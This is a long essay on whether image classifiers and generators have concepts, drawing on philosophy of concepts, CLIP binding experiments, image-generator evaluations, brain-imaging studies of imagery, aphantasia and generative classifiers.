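The argument that a perfect diffusion model must copy doesn't apply to classifiers, and neither do the findings about when copying begins. Both depend on the diffusion model's training task, which rewards reproducing training pictures from noise. A classifier's training rewards only correct labels, and a network can get every label right while discarding most of the information needed to reproduce the photographs. The findings do matter when a diffusion model serves as the image prior. If a picture made by classifier guidance copies a photograph, the copy most likely came from the diffusion model.

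Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory doesn't predict the inverted pictures in which parts of flamingos are scattered across the image. Like the networks in that theory, many classifiers are convolutional and have early layers that process only small patches, but a classifier's score depends on the whole picture. The theory's formula also describes estimating a clean image, whereas the inverted pictures come from a search for a high score.

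Domingos's theorem applies to classifiers, with the reservations about step size and smoothness. On his account, inverting a classifier means searching for a picture that is, by the network's measure of similarity, similar to the training pictures of birds and dissimilar to the others. The two-pixel network shows why the result need not look like any training picture. The search makes the first pixel brighter and the second darker, in the direction (2, −1), although both pixels were brighter than mid-grey in the only bird picture. This direction is a weighted combination of the two training pictures, but one weight is negative, so it exaggerates what distinguishes the bird from the other picture instead of blending the two.

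Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment would be easy to adapt to classifiers. Researchers could train two classifiers on separate halves of ImageNet, invert both for "bird" from the same starting noise with the same hand-designed prior, and compare the resulting pictures with each other and with the closest photographs in each half. If each picture resembled a photograph from its own classifier's half, the classifiers would be reproducing examples. If the two pictures showed the same kind of bird and neither resembled a training photograph, they would reflect what the two halves have in common. The metamer experiments suggest that pictures from standard classifiers might instead differ from each other and from every photograph, because each network has its own quirks far from the data. In that case, neither "blend" nor "concept" would accurately describe most of what the pictures contain.

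## Can the network combine what it has learned in new ways?

Anyone who has the concepts BIRD, HORSE and BLUE can think of a blue horse with a bird on its back, even if they have never seen one. Evans's generality constraint makes this ability a condition of having concepts. In 1998 Jerry Fodor used the same ability to argue that recognising things is not part of having a concept. If he was right, a classifier's skill at recognising birds doesn't count towards its having the concept BIRD.

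### The pet fish

The argument starts from a rule Fodor called the Compositionality Constraint, which *The Fodorian Fallacy* (Recanati, 2002) sets out and criticises. According to the rule, a property is essential to a concept only if it carries over to the complex concepts that contain that concept. Fodor thought we need this rule to explain why nobody can have the concept RED APPLE without having RED.

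Fodor then argued that the ability to recognise good examples doesn't carry over to combined concepts. Someone who can recognise good examples of pets and of fish may still be unable to recognise a good example of a pet fish, such as a goldfish, because it is not a very typical pet or a very typical fish. By Fodor's rule, this ability therefore isn't essential to PET or to FISH.

The pet fish case depends on considering only good examples of pets and fish. A person who could recognise every pet and every fish, however odd, could find the pet fish by checking whether an animal was both. But this doesn't work for all combinations. Recanati's example is a water tank, which is not both water and a tank, and being able to recognise water doesn't tell anyone what a water tank looks like from outside.

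Recanati accepts that recognitional abilities don't combine, but denies that this prevents them from being part of concepts. If having RED requires the ability to recognise red things, then anyone who has RED APPLE must have that ability, because RED is part of RED APPLE. They don't need a separate ability to recognise red apples. Fodor's rule requires this second ability, but the first is enough to explain why nobody has RED APPLE without RED.

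Fodor objected that his critics could only stipulate that the requirements for RED carry over to RED APPLE. Recanati answers that they carry over automatically once RED is part of the larger concept. *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions* (2010) also finds fallacies in Fodor's argument, but holds that a concept based purely on recognition was never a sensible idea.

Recanati's reply is convincing, and it means that a classifier's skill at recognising birds can be part of a concept. But the reply works only if the thinker can also use BIRD as a part of larger concepts. A list of separate scores for "bird", "horse" and "blue" provides no way to do that.

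### Asking for two categories at once

The simplest way to combine categories in an inversion is to add their scores and search for a picture that raises the total. Adding probabilities would be less useful, because a standard classifier's probabilities sum to 1 and a picture could reach the maximum by showing only one of the categories. Suppose a classifier gives these scores for "pet" and "fish":

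| Picture | "Pet" | "Fish" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A trout | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A goldfish in a bowl | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| A dog with fins and scales | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| A dog beside a trout | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The goldfish is the only pet fish in the table, but a search for the highest total would select the dog beside the trout. The total adds up the evidence for each category from anywhere in the picture, so it doesn't require one animal to be both a pet and a fish. An image prior would penalize the dog with fins, because such pictures are rare, but it would penalize the dog beside the trout much less.

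The same difficulty arises with properties. To get a red cube and a blue sphere, someone might add the scores for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere". A picture of a blue cube and a red sphere has the same colours and shapes, so it can get the same total. Linking each property to the right object is called binding, and a sum of separate scores can't represent it.

Fort and Whitaker, whose method inverts CLIP with a stack of resolutions, added the score for "a beautiful photo of Cambridge UK, detailed" to the score for "winter night" and got wintry views of the city after dark. They describe such pictures as evidence of compositional understanding. But winter and night apply to the whole scene, so the search didn't have to attach either to a particular object. A harder test would be to request a snowy church beside a green tree, and then a green church beside a snowy tree.

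Google's Inceptionism post contains some famous hybrids, including a "Pig-Snail", a "Camel-Bird" and a "Dog-Fish". Mordvintsev and colleagues made them by strengthening whatever a layer had detected in a photograph of clouds, so the clouds, not the researchers, determined which animals were combined and where. The hybrids show that the search can combine learned parts in arrangements that no training photograph contained, but not that anyone could choose the arrangement, for example by specifying a snail with a pig's head and then a pig with a snail's head.

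### CLIP and the red cube

CLIP accepts whole sentences, so a researcher can use the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere" without adding up separate scores. This helps only if CLIP's score changes when the colours are swapped. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested this with computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. The task was to match each picture to the correct label out of five.

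| What the picture shows | Example of a correct label | CLIP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | "red cube" | 92.4% | 20% |
| Two objects of different colours | "red cube", with a yellow sphere also present | 31.4% | 20% |
| Two objects in a spatial relation | "cylinder in front of cube" | 0% | 20% |

In the two-object test, two of the four wrong labels swapped the objects' colours, as in "yellow cube" and "red sphere". A system that correctly detected the colours and shapes present, but not which colour belonged to which shape, could rule out only the other two wrong labels. Choosing at random among the remaining three labels would give a score of about 33%, which is close to CLIP's 31.4%.

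The 0% score is worse than guessing. CLIP never chose a label that named the wrong objects. Exactly half of the labels it chose swapped the two objects, and the rest reversed the relation. All the pictures in this part of the test showed a cylinder in front of a cube, so CLIP would produce these results if it always gave the highest score to one false label, such as "cylinder behind cube". On a larger set of pictures with other arrangements, it scored 26.8%. The 0% therefore probably comes from a fixed bias towards certain phrases, and CLIP's general performance on relations is closer to guessing.

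CLIP did worse after further training on such pictures. It then labelled 86.9% of the two-object training pictures correctly, but only 0.25% of pictures with new combinations of colour and shape. It had learned which labels were correct in training instead of how colours and shapes combine.

CLIP can usually succeed at its original training task without learning binding. The task is to match each picture with its own caption among many others, and the others rarely include the same words in a different order. If only one caption in the batch mentions a cube and a sphere, a list of the things in the picture is enough to find it.

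These tests compare a picture with a text, so CLIP could fail them even if its picture embeddings record which object is red. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) examined the two kinds of embedding separately in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the properties swapped 50% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a particular object's colour from the picture embedding alone. The probe was right 95% to 99% of the time on pictures with combinations of colour and object that it had not seen.

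So the picture embeddings contain the pairing, and CLIP fails mostly at matching them with the text. Koishigarina and colleagues found that multiplying the text embeddings by a single matrix, a fixed grid of learned numbers, improved the matching considerably without any change to CLIP itself.

However, a probe can find information that a network has done little to organise. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) reports that a probe could identify the objects in a scene 71% of the time from an untrained network's embeddings of pictures, compared with 96% for CLIP. It also reports that CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of one embedding for each object in it. Subtracting the embedding for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube gives nearly the embedding of the same scene with the cube changed from red to blue.

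According to Uselis and colleagues, CLIP lacks a general rule for making the embedding of a red cube from "red" and "cube". They trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene embeddings from a list of the colours and shapes, and tested them on objects left out of the training. A probe could usually read the individual colours and shapes from the predicted picture embeddings, but it identified the right combinations less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to have learned each combination more or less separately.

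Uselis and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch on artificial scenes, using CLIP's type of training. When there were 400 possible objects, the networks could identify new ones after seeing about half of them in training. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on new ones rose from below guessing to nearly perfect as the share seen in training went from 30% to 40%. The networks that succeeded combined properties approximately by multiplying them. Simple numbers show why this helps. Let red be 1, blue 2, cube 3 and sphere 5:

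- Adding gives 1 + 3 + 2 + 5 = 11 for a red cube and a blue sphere, and also 2 + 3 + 1 + 5 = 11 for a blue cube and a red sphere.
- Multiplying within each object gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 for the first scene and 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11 for the second.

Training a network to match inputs with descriptions can therefore teach it to bind properties to objects, even in combinations it has not seen in training. The toy scenes contained at most two objects, and in the main experiments the networks received lists of symbols instead of pictures, though the researchers report similar findings with pixels. The result also does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's old objection, since whether the same network design learned to combine properties depended on how many examples it had seen.

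### Image generators built on CLIP

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (2022) draws pictures from CLIP embeddings. It could draw a radish in a tutu walking a dog, and many people took this as proof that it combined ideas as people do. Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested it on plainer requests in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They chose 15 relations, such as "in", "under", "touching" and "helping", and made five prompts for each by randomly pairing everyday objects, people and animals. DALL-E 2 produced 18 pictures for each of the 75 prompts, and 169 people selected the ones that matched the prompt.

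On average, people judged that a picture matched its prompt only 22.2% of the time, but the rate varied widely between prompts. It was 87% for "child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". The word "touching" means the same in both, so Conwell and Ullman suspect that the first prompt succeeded because pictures of children with bowls usually show them touching. DALL-E 2 also easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon.

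In *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf (2025) uses these results and several others to argue against Cameron Buckner, who had praised DALL-E and its successors for making pictures that depend on the grammar of the prompt. In one of the other studies, Amita Kamath and colleagues did arithmetic on CLIP's embeddings. Subtracting "mug under table" from "mug on table" and adding "bowl under table" should give "bowl on table", but it rarely did. Weiskopf concludes that these networks lack the resources to combine concepts. Since people can combine them, he argues, such networks can't explain how human imagination works.

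The evidence Weiskopf cites is good evidence about CLIP and the generators of that period, but weaker evidence about what this type of network can do. He describes Lewis and colleagues' test as one of image generation, but CLIP only chose between labels, and Koishigarina and colleagues' results suggest that much of the problem lies in how CLIP matches images to labels. He considers the objection that better training data might fix the failures, and replies that the data would also have to resemble what people experience. That is a reasonable demand on a theory of the human mind, but it doesn't bear on whether a network trained on data unlike human experience can combine concepts.

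### Scott Alexander's bet

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that image generators would master such prompts within three years. According to Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, there were five prompts, including "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". The generator could make ten pictures for each, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail.

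| Date | Generator | Prompts satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | best available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

The early failures were often failures of binding. The pictures had an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but the astronaut was wearing the lipstick.

The scores depended partly on the judge. Alexander declared victory in September 2022, but professional raters from Surge AI accepted only one of the three prompts he had counted. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credited Imagen 3 with four prompts, while Alexander credited it with three. The test was also lenient because it allowed ten attempts at each prompt, so a generator that got a scene right only 10% of the time would still have a 65% chance of passing.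 Success also varied widely between prompts. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, written by Chen for Surge AI, reports that nine of ten pictures were right for a man looking at a cat in a top hat, but that DALL-E 3 still could not draw a bell on a llama's tail. These issues no longer mattered much by June 2025, because GPT-4o got all five prompts right at the first attempt.

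Alexander takes this as support for his view that understanding is only matching deeper patterns. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that anyone has solved composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. Marcus also found new failures within minutes. He asked GPT-4o for five characters in a row, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. In the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

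Alexander had also reported that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compares this to a person who hears a long list once and has to remember it. The comparison fits his fox better than Marcus's bear, since "a bear with three heads" isn't hard to remember. Bears nearly always have one head, so the generator has to depart from what was most common in its training images.

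Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, measured the effect of unusual scenes. They repeated Conwell and Ullman's experiment with DALL-E 3, rewording about a third of the prompts to satisfy OpenAI's content rules. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation they compared, and for "on", "in" and "near" people accepted over 80% of its pictures. But the acceptance rate fell significantly when the researchers reversed the roles in a prompt, such as changing a tiger chasing a rabbit to a rabbit chasing a tiger. It was also low for most prompts that combined two relations. Unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation, because the plausibility a language model assigned to a prompt correlated only very weakly (0.09) with how well DALL-E 3 drew it.

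### Image generators in 2026

Newer generators can handle much stranger requests. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut as an example in 2022, so OpenAI may have prepared for it, but the full combination is unlikely to have been in any training data.

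The standard test of composition, GenEval, has become too easy. Its prompts specify several objects with given colours, numbers and positions, and *VisionDirector* (2025) reports a score of 0.94 out of 1. Many of the remaining failures are mistakes by the automatic marker. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked 227 pictures that the marker had rejected and judged 190 of them correct.

Image generators still do poorly on harder tests, especially those involving spatial relations. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) tested 23 generators by asking questions about the pictures they made. Google's Nano Banana scored 75.3% on the properties of objects, but 31.8% on comparisons between objects and 33.5% on scenes where one object partly hides another. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) also found that generators struggle with several objects, exact numbers and spatial relations.

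Current generators combine objects and properties in ways that were not in their training images, and do so much more reliably than DALL-E 2 did. They are still less reliable with complicated arrangements. They therefore fail the generality constraint if it is read strictly, but people also lose track of arrangements as they get longer.

### What made the difference?

An inverted classifier could benefit from this progress only if the gains came from networks that recognise things. Much of the evidence suggests they came from language models instead. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early generator, used only CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. According to *oboro* (2025), it was good at individual concepts but failed at complex compositions, and the breakthrough came when Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 added T5, a language model trained on text. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) gives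 a similar history and notes that larger text encoders produced better pictures in Google's tests for Imagen.

Comparisons that change only the text encoder have more mixed results. In *DiT-Air* (2025), a version of CLIP did best on most measures, but a language model did best on GenEval, the measure focused on composition. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that using only the last layer of a large language model worked less well than using T5. A language model therefore seems to help with composition in particular, if engineers connect it properly.

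An image generator may get help from another system. The language model GPT-4 sometimes revises the prompts people give to DALL-E 3 before drawing starts, so Fu and colleagues made sure theirs went in unchanged. In *VisionDirector*, a planning program checks each picture against the prompt and corrects it in up to six rounds, which improved the binding of properties and relative positions most.

Recognition networks have improved too. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) gave CLIP further training and reports gains on a test called ARO of 14.4% for relations, 21.9% for word order and 5.8% for properties. Lewis and colleagues warn that some ARO questions can be answered without looking at the picture. Even so, these gains and Uselis and colleagues' experiments together show that CLIP's original weakness is not a fixed limit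 of networks that learn by matching.

Generators such as Stable Diffusion use only the text half of CLIP, and a separate diffusion model does the drawing. Their successes therefore don't show that an inverted classifier can combine what it has learned. An ordinary ImageNet classifier doesn't take sentences as input, so a user can't request a bird on a horse instead of a horse on a bird. Inverting CLIP makes the request possible, but if the two sentences have almost the same embedding, the search has almost the same target for both.

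Koishigarina and colleagues' linear step could be used to distinguish what CLIP's picture half has learned from what its text half can specify. Researchers could invert CLIP for "a red cube and a blue sphere" and for "a blue cube and a red sphere", with and without the linear step, using the same starting noise and a prior that contains no photographs. People who didn't know the prompts would say which object was red. If the colours were right only with the linear step, the picture half would have had the information needed to draw the correct combination, but the original text embedding would have failed to specify it.

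## Does producing examples show more understanding than recognising them?

A system that can draw a bird seems to understand more than one that can only label a photograph of a bird. Agüera y Arcas thinks that the two abilities come together. He ended the 2016 TED talk in which he explained inversion by arguing that any being able to perceive things is also able to create them. The argument has three steps:

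1. Networks trained only to recognise things can run in reverse and generate pictures of those things.
2. Recognising and generating therefore use "exactly the same machinery".
3. Any creature that can recognise things in this way, even an alien, can therefore also create.

He extends the argument from networks to creatures by adding that the brain is computational, but a computational brain could still have no way to run its visual system in reverse. Another problem is that the networks did not make the pictures in the talk on their own.

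### What the search program adds

In the talk's equation, x × w = y, the weights w are the same whether someone solves for the label y or the picture x. But solving for x also takes a program that sets the target, stores the picture, calculates how to change each pixel and stops the process. An ordinary classifier has no part that does any of this. Agüera y Arcas says that avoiding the mixed viewpoints of his portrait takes a guide image or "guide statistics", so some of the picture's coherence also has to come from outside the classifier.

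A classifier's role in inversion is similar to that of a crime witness working with a police artist. A witness who can't draw may still help the artist produce a good portrait by saying after each change whether it looks more or less like the suspect. The likeness comes from the witness's memory, but the artist does the drawing. The similarity is especially close when the search uses only the classifier's scores, as the evolutionary algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues did. Inversion shows that the network contains information about how birds look, but that information alone isn't enough to generate pictures of them.

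In principle, a program could generate pictures from any network that answers yes or no, by trying every possible picture and keeping the ones that get a yes. There are 2¹⁰⁰ black-and-white pictures of 10×10 pixels, so at a billion pictures a second this would take about 40 trillion years. If that counts as being able to generate, then any network that can recognise pictures can also generate them, and we learn little about a particular network from the fact that it can.

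Agüera y Arcas could reply that the line between the network and the program is arbitrary. A plain search program contains no information about birds, and people say that the network learned even though an outside program trained it. This is a fair point, and we can treat the network and the program as one system that generates pictures. But his conclusion was about any being that can recognise things, and many such beings might have nothing that plays the program's part. The argument shows only that someone could make them generate examples by adding such a part.

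Agüera y Arcas has since defended machine understanding in another way. Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, asked him whether language models are limited by being statistical. He agreed that they are in some sense just statistics, but said that compressing statistics forces understanding. For example, there are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, so a system that can't memorise them all has to find a procedure. This argument doesn't depend on generation, and it could apply to a classifier that has to sort a million photographs with limited storage. How much it shows about understanding depends on what the classifier keeps, which might be a shortcut.

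### Seeing and imagining in the brain

Human brains seem to use some of the same machinery for both tasks. Wadia and colleagues (2026), in *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex*, recorded single neurons in a region important for recognising objects, in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to monitor their seizures.

According to *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026), the team ran the pictures through AlexNet, the classifier from earlier sections, and reduced its response to each picture to 50 numbers. These numbers predicted the neurons' activity well. About 80% of the neurons that responded to pictures fired according to where an object lay along a particular direction in the space of features. The team used this code to reconstruct the object that a participant was looking at.

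Participants then imagined some of the objects they had seen. About 40% of the neurons that followed the code became active again and responded much as they had during viewing. According to Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026), the team could reconstruct the imagined objects. Fleming and Dijkstra think the 40% figure probably understates the overlap, because the recordings are noisy.

Wadia and colleagues take this as evidence that the brain contains a generative model. It is good evidence for shared machinery, but the participants were recalling objects they had already seen, which is less than creating new ones. The team also plans to look for the source of the signal that starts the reactivation. If the signal comes from outside this region, the brain too has something that does the job of the search program. In a person, though, it belongs to the same mind, which can decide to picture a bird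 and then use the picture to answer a question.

### A man who could not recognise his own drawings

Brain damage can disrupt a person's ability to recognise objects without disrupting their ability to picture them, which suggests that the two abilities don't use exactly the same machinery. *Dissociation between mental imagery and object recognition in a brain-damaged patient* (Behrmann, Winocur and Moscovitch, 1992) describes this in C.K., a man who had injured his head in a car accident in 1988. He could see fine detail, but he could name only 18 of 60 line drawings, whereas people of his age and education name about 57. He called a dart a feather duster and an asparagus "a rose twig with thorns".

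The researchers read him the names of 30 things whose pictures he had failed to recognise, and he drew 29 of them well, including a helicopter, a camel and an abacus. The exception was a seahorse, which he said he had not seen for a long time. When they later showed him his own drawings, he could not identify any of them.

C.K. had kept his knowledge of objects. He could name them by touch with his eyes closed, and he defined a duck as an animal with webbed feet and a bill. In a longer report, *Intact Visual Imagery and Impaired Visual Perception* (1994), Behrmann, Moscovitch and Winocur asked him which of two objects was larger. He got all 30 pairs right when he heard the names, but only 19 when he saw drawings of the same objects, which is close to chance.

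He could even recognise things he had put together in his mind. One task was to imagine the letter B, turn it 90° to the left, put a triangle pointing downwards beneath it and remove the horizontal line. The result is a heart. C.K. identified 11 of 12 such images. He did not recognise the twelfth, a wine glass. He drew it correctly when asked, but could not recognise the drawing either.

The 1994 report describes two men with the opposite problem. R.M. and D.W. recognised objects normally but could not draw them from memory. D.W. also could not say whether a named animal had a long or a short tail. Because a person can lose either ability and keep the other, neither is just a harder version of the other.

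Behrmann and colleagues still think that imagery and perception share a store of knowledge about how things look, but not every process that uses it. In their model, the accident damaged an intermediate stage at which the brain groups lines and patches into whole objects. Information from C.K.'s eyes could not get past this stage in usable form, but his memory could still supply images. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn similarly argues that imagery can survive when the processing of input fails, because it uses information already in memory.

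R.M. and D.W. are a bigger problem for Agüera y Arcas's view than C.K. is, because they could perceive objects but not picture them. He might answer that they still had the information. If researchers tried Gosselin and Schyns's method on R.M., the patches of noise he accepted as camels might average out to a picture of one. The researchers would then have run him in reverse, but he still would not be able to draw a camel. So being invertible by an outside procedure is not the same as being able to generate examples, even for a person who has the concept.

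These are single cases, and C.K. had an unusual talent for drawing. He had also learned what things look like by seeing them normally for many years. His case shows that someone can keep the ability to draw objects after losing the ability to recognise them, but not that anyone could learn to draw objects without first being able to recognise them.

### Concepts without mental images

Roughly 4% of people have aphantasia, the neurologist Adam Zeman's name for a lifelong inability to form mental pictures at will. The philosophers Uku Tooming and Roomet Jakapi use the condition to argue against Hume's view that general thought relies on images of particular things. They point out that people with aphantasia reason about geometry, morality and mathematics as well as anyone else (Research in Estonia, 2026). Zeman's 2024 research review, *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia*, links the condition in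 some people to weaker memory for their own past and more difficulty recognising faces, but neither is a failure to understand what a bird is.

Barsalou's simulators do not have to produce conscious images, which gives defenders of his theory a good reply. Speed, Geraerds and McRae (2025), in *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, tested whether people with aphantasia simulate unconsciously. They showed 30 people with aphantasia and 29 others the name of an object, such as "bull", followed by a second word, such as "horns", and asked whether the second word named a physical part of the object.

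In the easy version, the wrong pairs were unrelated, like "apple" and "cloud", so participants could answer by checking whether the words went together. In the hard version, the wrong pairs were related too, like "banana" and "chimpanzee". Earlier work suggests that people then have to simulate the object. Correct "yes" answers took 956 milliseconds on average in the hard version and 819 in the easy one. The two groups did not differ reliably in speed or accuracy.

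In the hard version, both groups also tended to answer faster about parts that other people had reported seeing in their first mental image of the object. Speed and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia simulate objects without being aware of it. But all the visual ratings together explained less than 1% of the variation in response times in either group, and the ratings might reflect facts that people also store in words. With about 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference between the groups.

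There are other ways to explain how people with aphantasia manage. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, suggests that they can still imagine spatial layouts, and combine this with factual knowledge. *Loss of imagery phenomenology with intact visuo-spatial task performance* (2010) describes a patient, MX, who suddenly stopped experiencing mental images but scored normally on standard tests of imagery. Either the tests don't require images, or MX was still producing images without experiencing them.

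A person can have the concept BIRD without being able to picture birds at will. Whether having the concept requires some unconscious form of generation is an open question. If it does, asking for a picture is an unreliable test, because a person or a network might simulate birds internally without being able to output the result.

The patients tell us less about whether generating examples is sufficient for having a concept. C.K. could define objects and identify them by touch, so his drawings were not the only evidence that he had concepts of them. A clearer test would be a person who could draw camels perfectly but could not identify them by any sense or say anything about them. Their drawing would be more like copying a word in a script they can't read, and on an inferential account they would not have the concept.

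### Using a generator to recognise things

Researchers can also work in the other direction and make a generator classify. If all the categories are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a simple method, which is to choose the label under which the picture is most probable:

predicted label = the k that makes P(x | k) largest

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, applied this to three systems built to turn text into pictures. Parti generates a picture piece by piece and can calculate the probability directly. For Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which are diffusion models, the researchers approximated it by adding noise to the test picture and having the model remove the noise once for each label, with prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". They took as the answer the label whose cleaned-up picture came closest to the original.

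The earlier one-pixel example had two categories of image, centred at brightness +1 and −1. Suppose the test picture has a brightness of 0.5, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 changes it to 0.3. The best estimate of the original is 0.65 if the picture belongs to the first category and −0.35 if it belongs to the second. The squared errors are about 0.02 and 0.72, so the method correctly assigns the picture to the first category. If the noise had changed the brightness to 1.4, the errors would have been 0.49 and 0.09, and the method would have assigned the picture to the second. It therefore averages the errors over many rounds of noise.

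Jaini and colleagues tested the three generators on 17 sets of difficult pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. They compared the results with those of 90 people and many ordinary classifiers. The earlier test, which pairs one object's shape with another's texture, measures shape bias. Error consistency measures whether a system gets the same pictures wrong as people do more often than chance would produce. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures by chance. If they match on 84%, that is halfway from 68% to 100%, so their error consistency is 0.5.

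| System | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, with 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

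People have an average shape bias of 96%, so the generators rely on shape about as much as people do. Imagen also had the most human-like errors, although people's errors resemble each other's considerably more closely. But the most accurate system in the table is a classifier, and CLIP's errors are more human-like than those of two of the three generators.

Learning to generate may not have caused the high shape bias. Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training hides fine texture and leaves only broad shapes. To test this, they added the same kind of noise to the training pictures of an ordinary ResNet-50. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, although it never learned to generate pictures. Its accuracy and its error consistency with people fell, so a preference for shape isn't enough to make a network see as people do.

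Later work weakens the case further. The training that Lu and colleagues modelled on human development raised shape bias even more, again without teaching the network to generate anything. Burgert and Kim and their colleagues have also found faults in the test itself. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that models that take in pictures and answer in words also make more human-like errors on these images than ImageNet classifiers do. Those models don't generate pictures, so training on language, or on larger and more varied collections of pictures, may account for part of the resemblance.

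Two of Jaini and colleagues' other findings suggest that generation and recognition are linked in these systems. All three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated pictures, and they also struggled to produce an upside-down dog on request. People see the famous duck-rabbit drawing as either a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, and the generators turned the drawing into one or the other, depending on the prompt.

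A fourth generator, Muse, makes good pictures but classified even clean photographs at about chance level. When Muse could not produce a convincing picture for a label, it left the original almost unchanged, so the wrong label had the smallest error. Jaini and colleagues say that another method might get better classifications from Muse.

Imagen needs an outside procedure to recognise images, just as a classifier needs one to generate them. The researchers' program supplies the list of categories, compares the results and picks the best match. If a classifier doesn't count as able to generate because someone else's program runs the search, then by the same standard Imagen doesn't count as able to recognise. In both cases, the experiments show how much information a network has about each category and how easily a simple program can extract it.

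### The generative AI paradox

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." This implies that understanding something requires being able to create it, and R.M. and D.W. are evidence against that. Feynman's remark doesn't imply the converse, that whatever can create something also understands it. West and colleagues (2023) tested the converse on AI models in *The Generative AI Paradox*. They hypothesised that if a person and a model generate equally well, the person will understand considerably better.

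They tested understanding in two ways. In selective tests, the model had to pick the right answer from several options instead of producing one. In interrogative tests, it answered questions about something a model had generated. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, and then said they had sketched only one design.

In the selective tests on language, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 generated better answers than people but chose worse ones on 10 of 13 sets of tasks. The gap depended on how obviously wrong the other options were. GPT-4 always picked the correct summary when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high in both cases. West and colleagues suggest that training causes the gap, because it directly rewards reproducing what people write and rewards understanding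 only where it helps with that.

The results for pictures are much weaker evidence. Midjourney made the pictures, but other systems, including CLIP, did the selecting and answered the questions. If one person paints a scene and another misdescribes it, the mistake doesn't show whether the painter understood the scene. West and colleagues also did not measure how well people make pictures, but assumed that an average person could not match Midjourney's style. That is surely true, but style has little to do with whether a picture shows the right things. On accuracy, generation did worse than selection.

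C.K. would also have failed a selective test on his own drawings, though he clearly understood what he was drawing. Failing to recognise one's own work is therefore not enough to show a lack of understanding. C.K. had a specific fault in processing visual input, and he could show what he knew in other ways. GPT-4 read and wrote in the same medium, so its failure has no such obvious explanation.

The 2023 scores are a poor guide to current models. Engineers now sometimes use recognition to correct generation, as in *VisionDirector*'s rounds of checking, which suggests that recognition is not generally the weaker ability. But separate systems often do the drawing and the checking, so a fair test of the paradox would use one model that can do both. It would draw a bird on a horse and then, with no record of the prompt, identify which animal is on top.

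An inverted classifier will almost always recognise its own picture of a bird, because the picture was made by searching for an image with a high "bird" score. Its success is therefore little evidence of understanding. Questions that the search did not optimise for, such as which way the bird is facing or whether it could fly away, would be a better test, but an ordinary classifier cannot answer them.

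## Do theories of concepts count these networks as having them?

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the dispute over language models to older disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The dispute over image classifiers is much the same. Philosophers who accept the same experimental results reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what something must do to count as a concept.

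### Buckner's answer to Locke and Hume

Buckner gives the most favourable account. He thinks these networks solve two problems that defeated the British empiricists, who held that general ideas come from experience.

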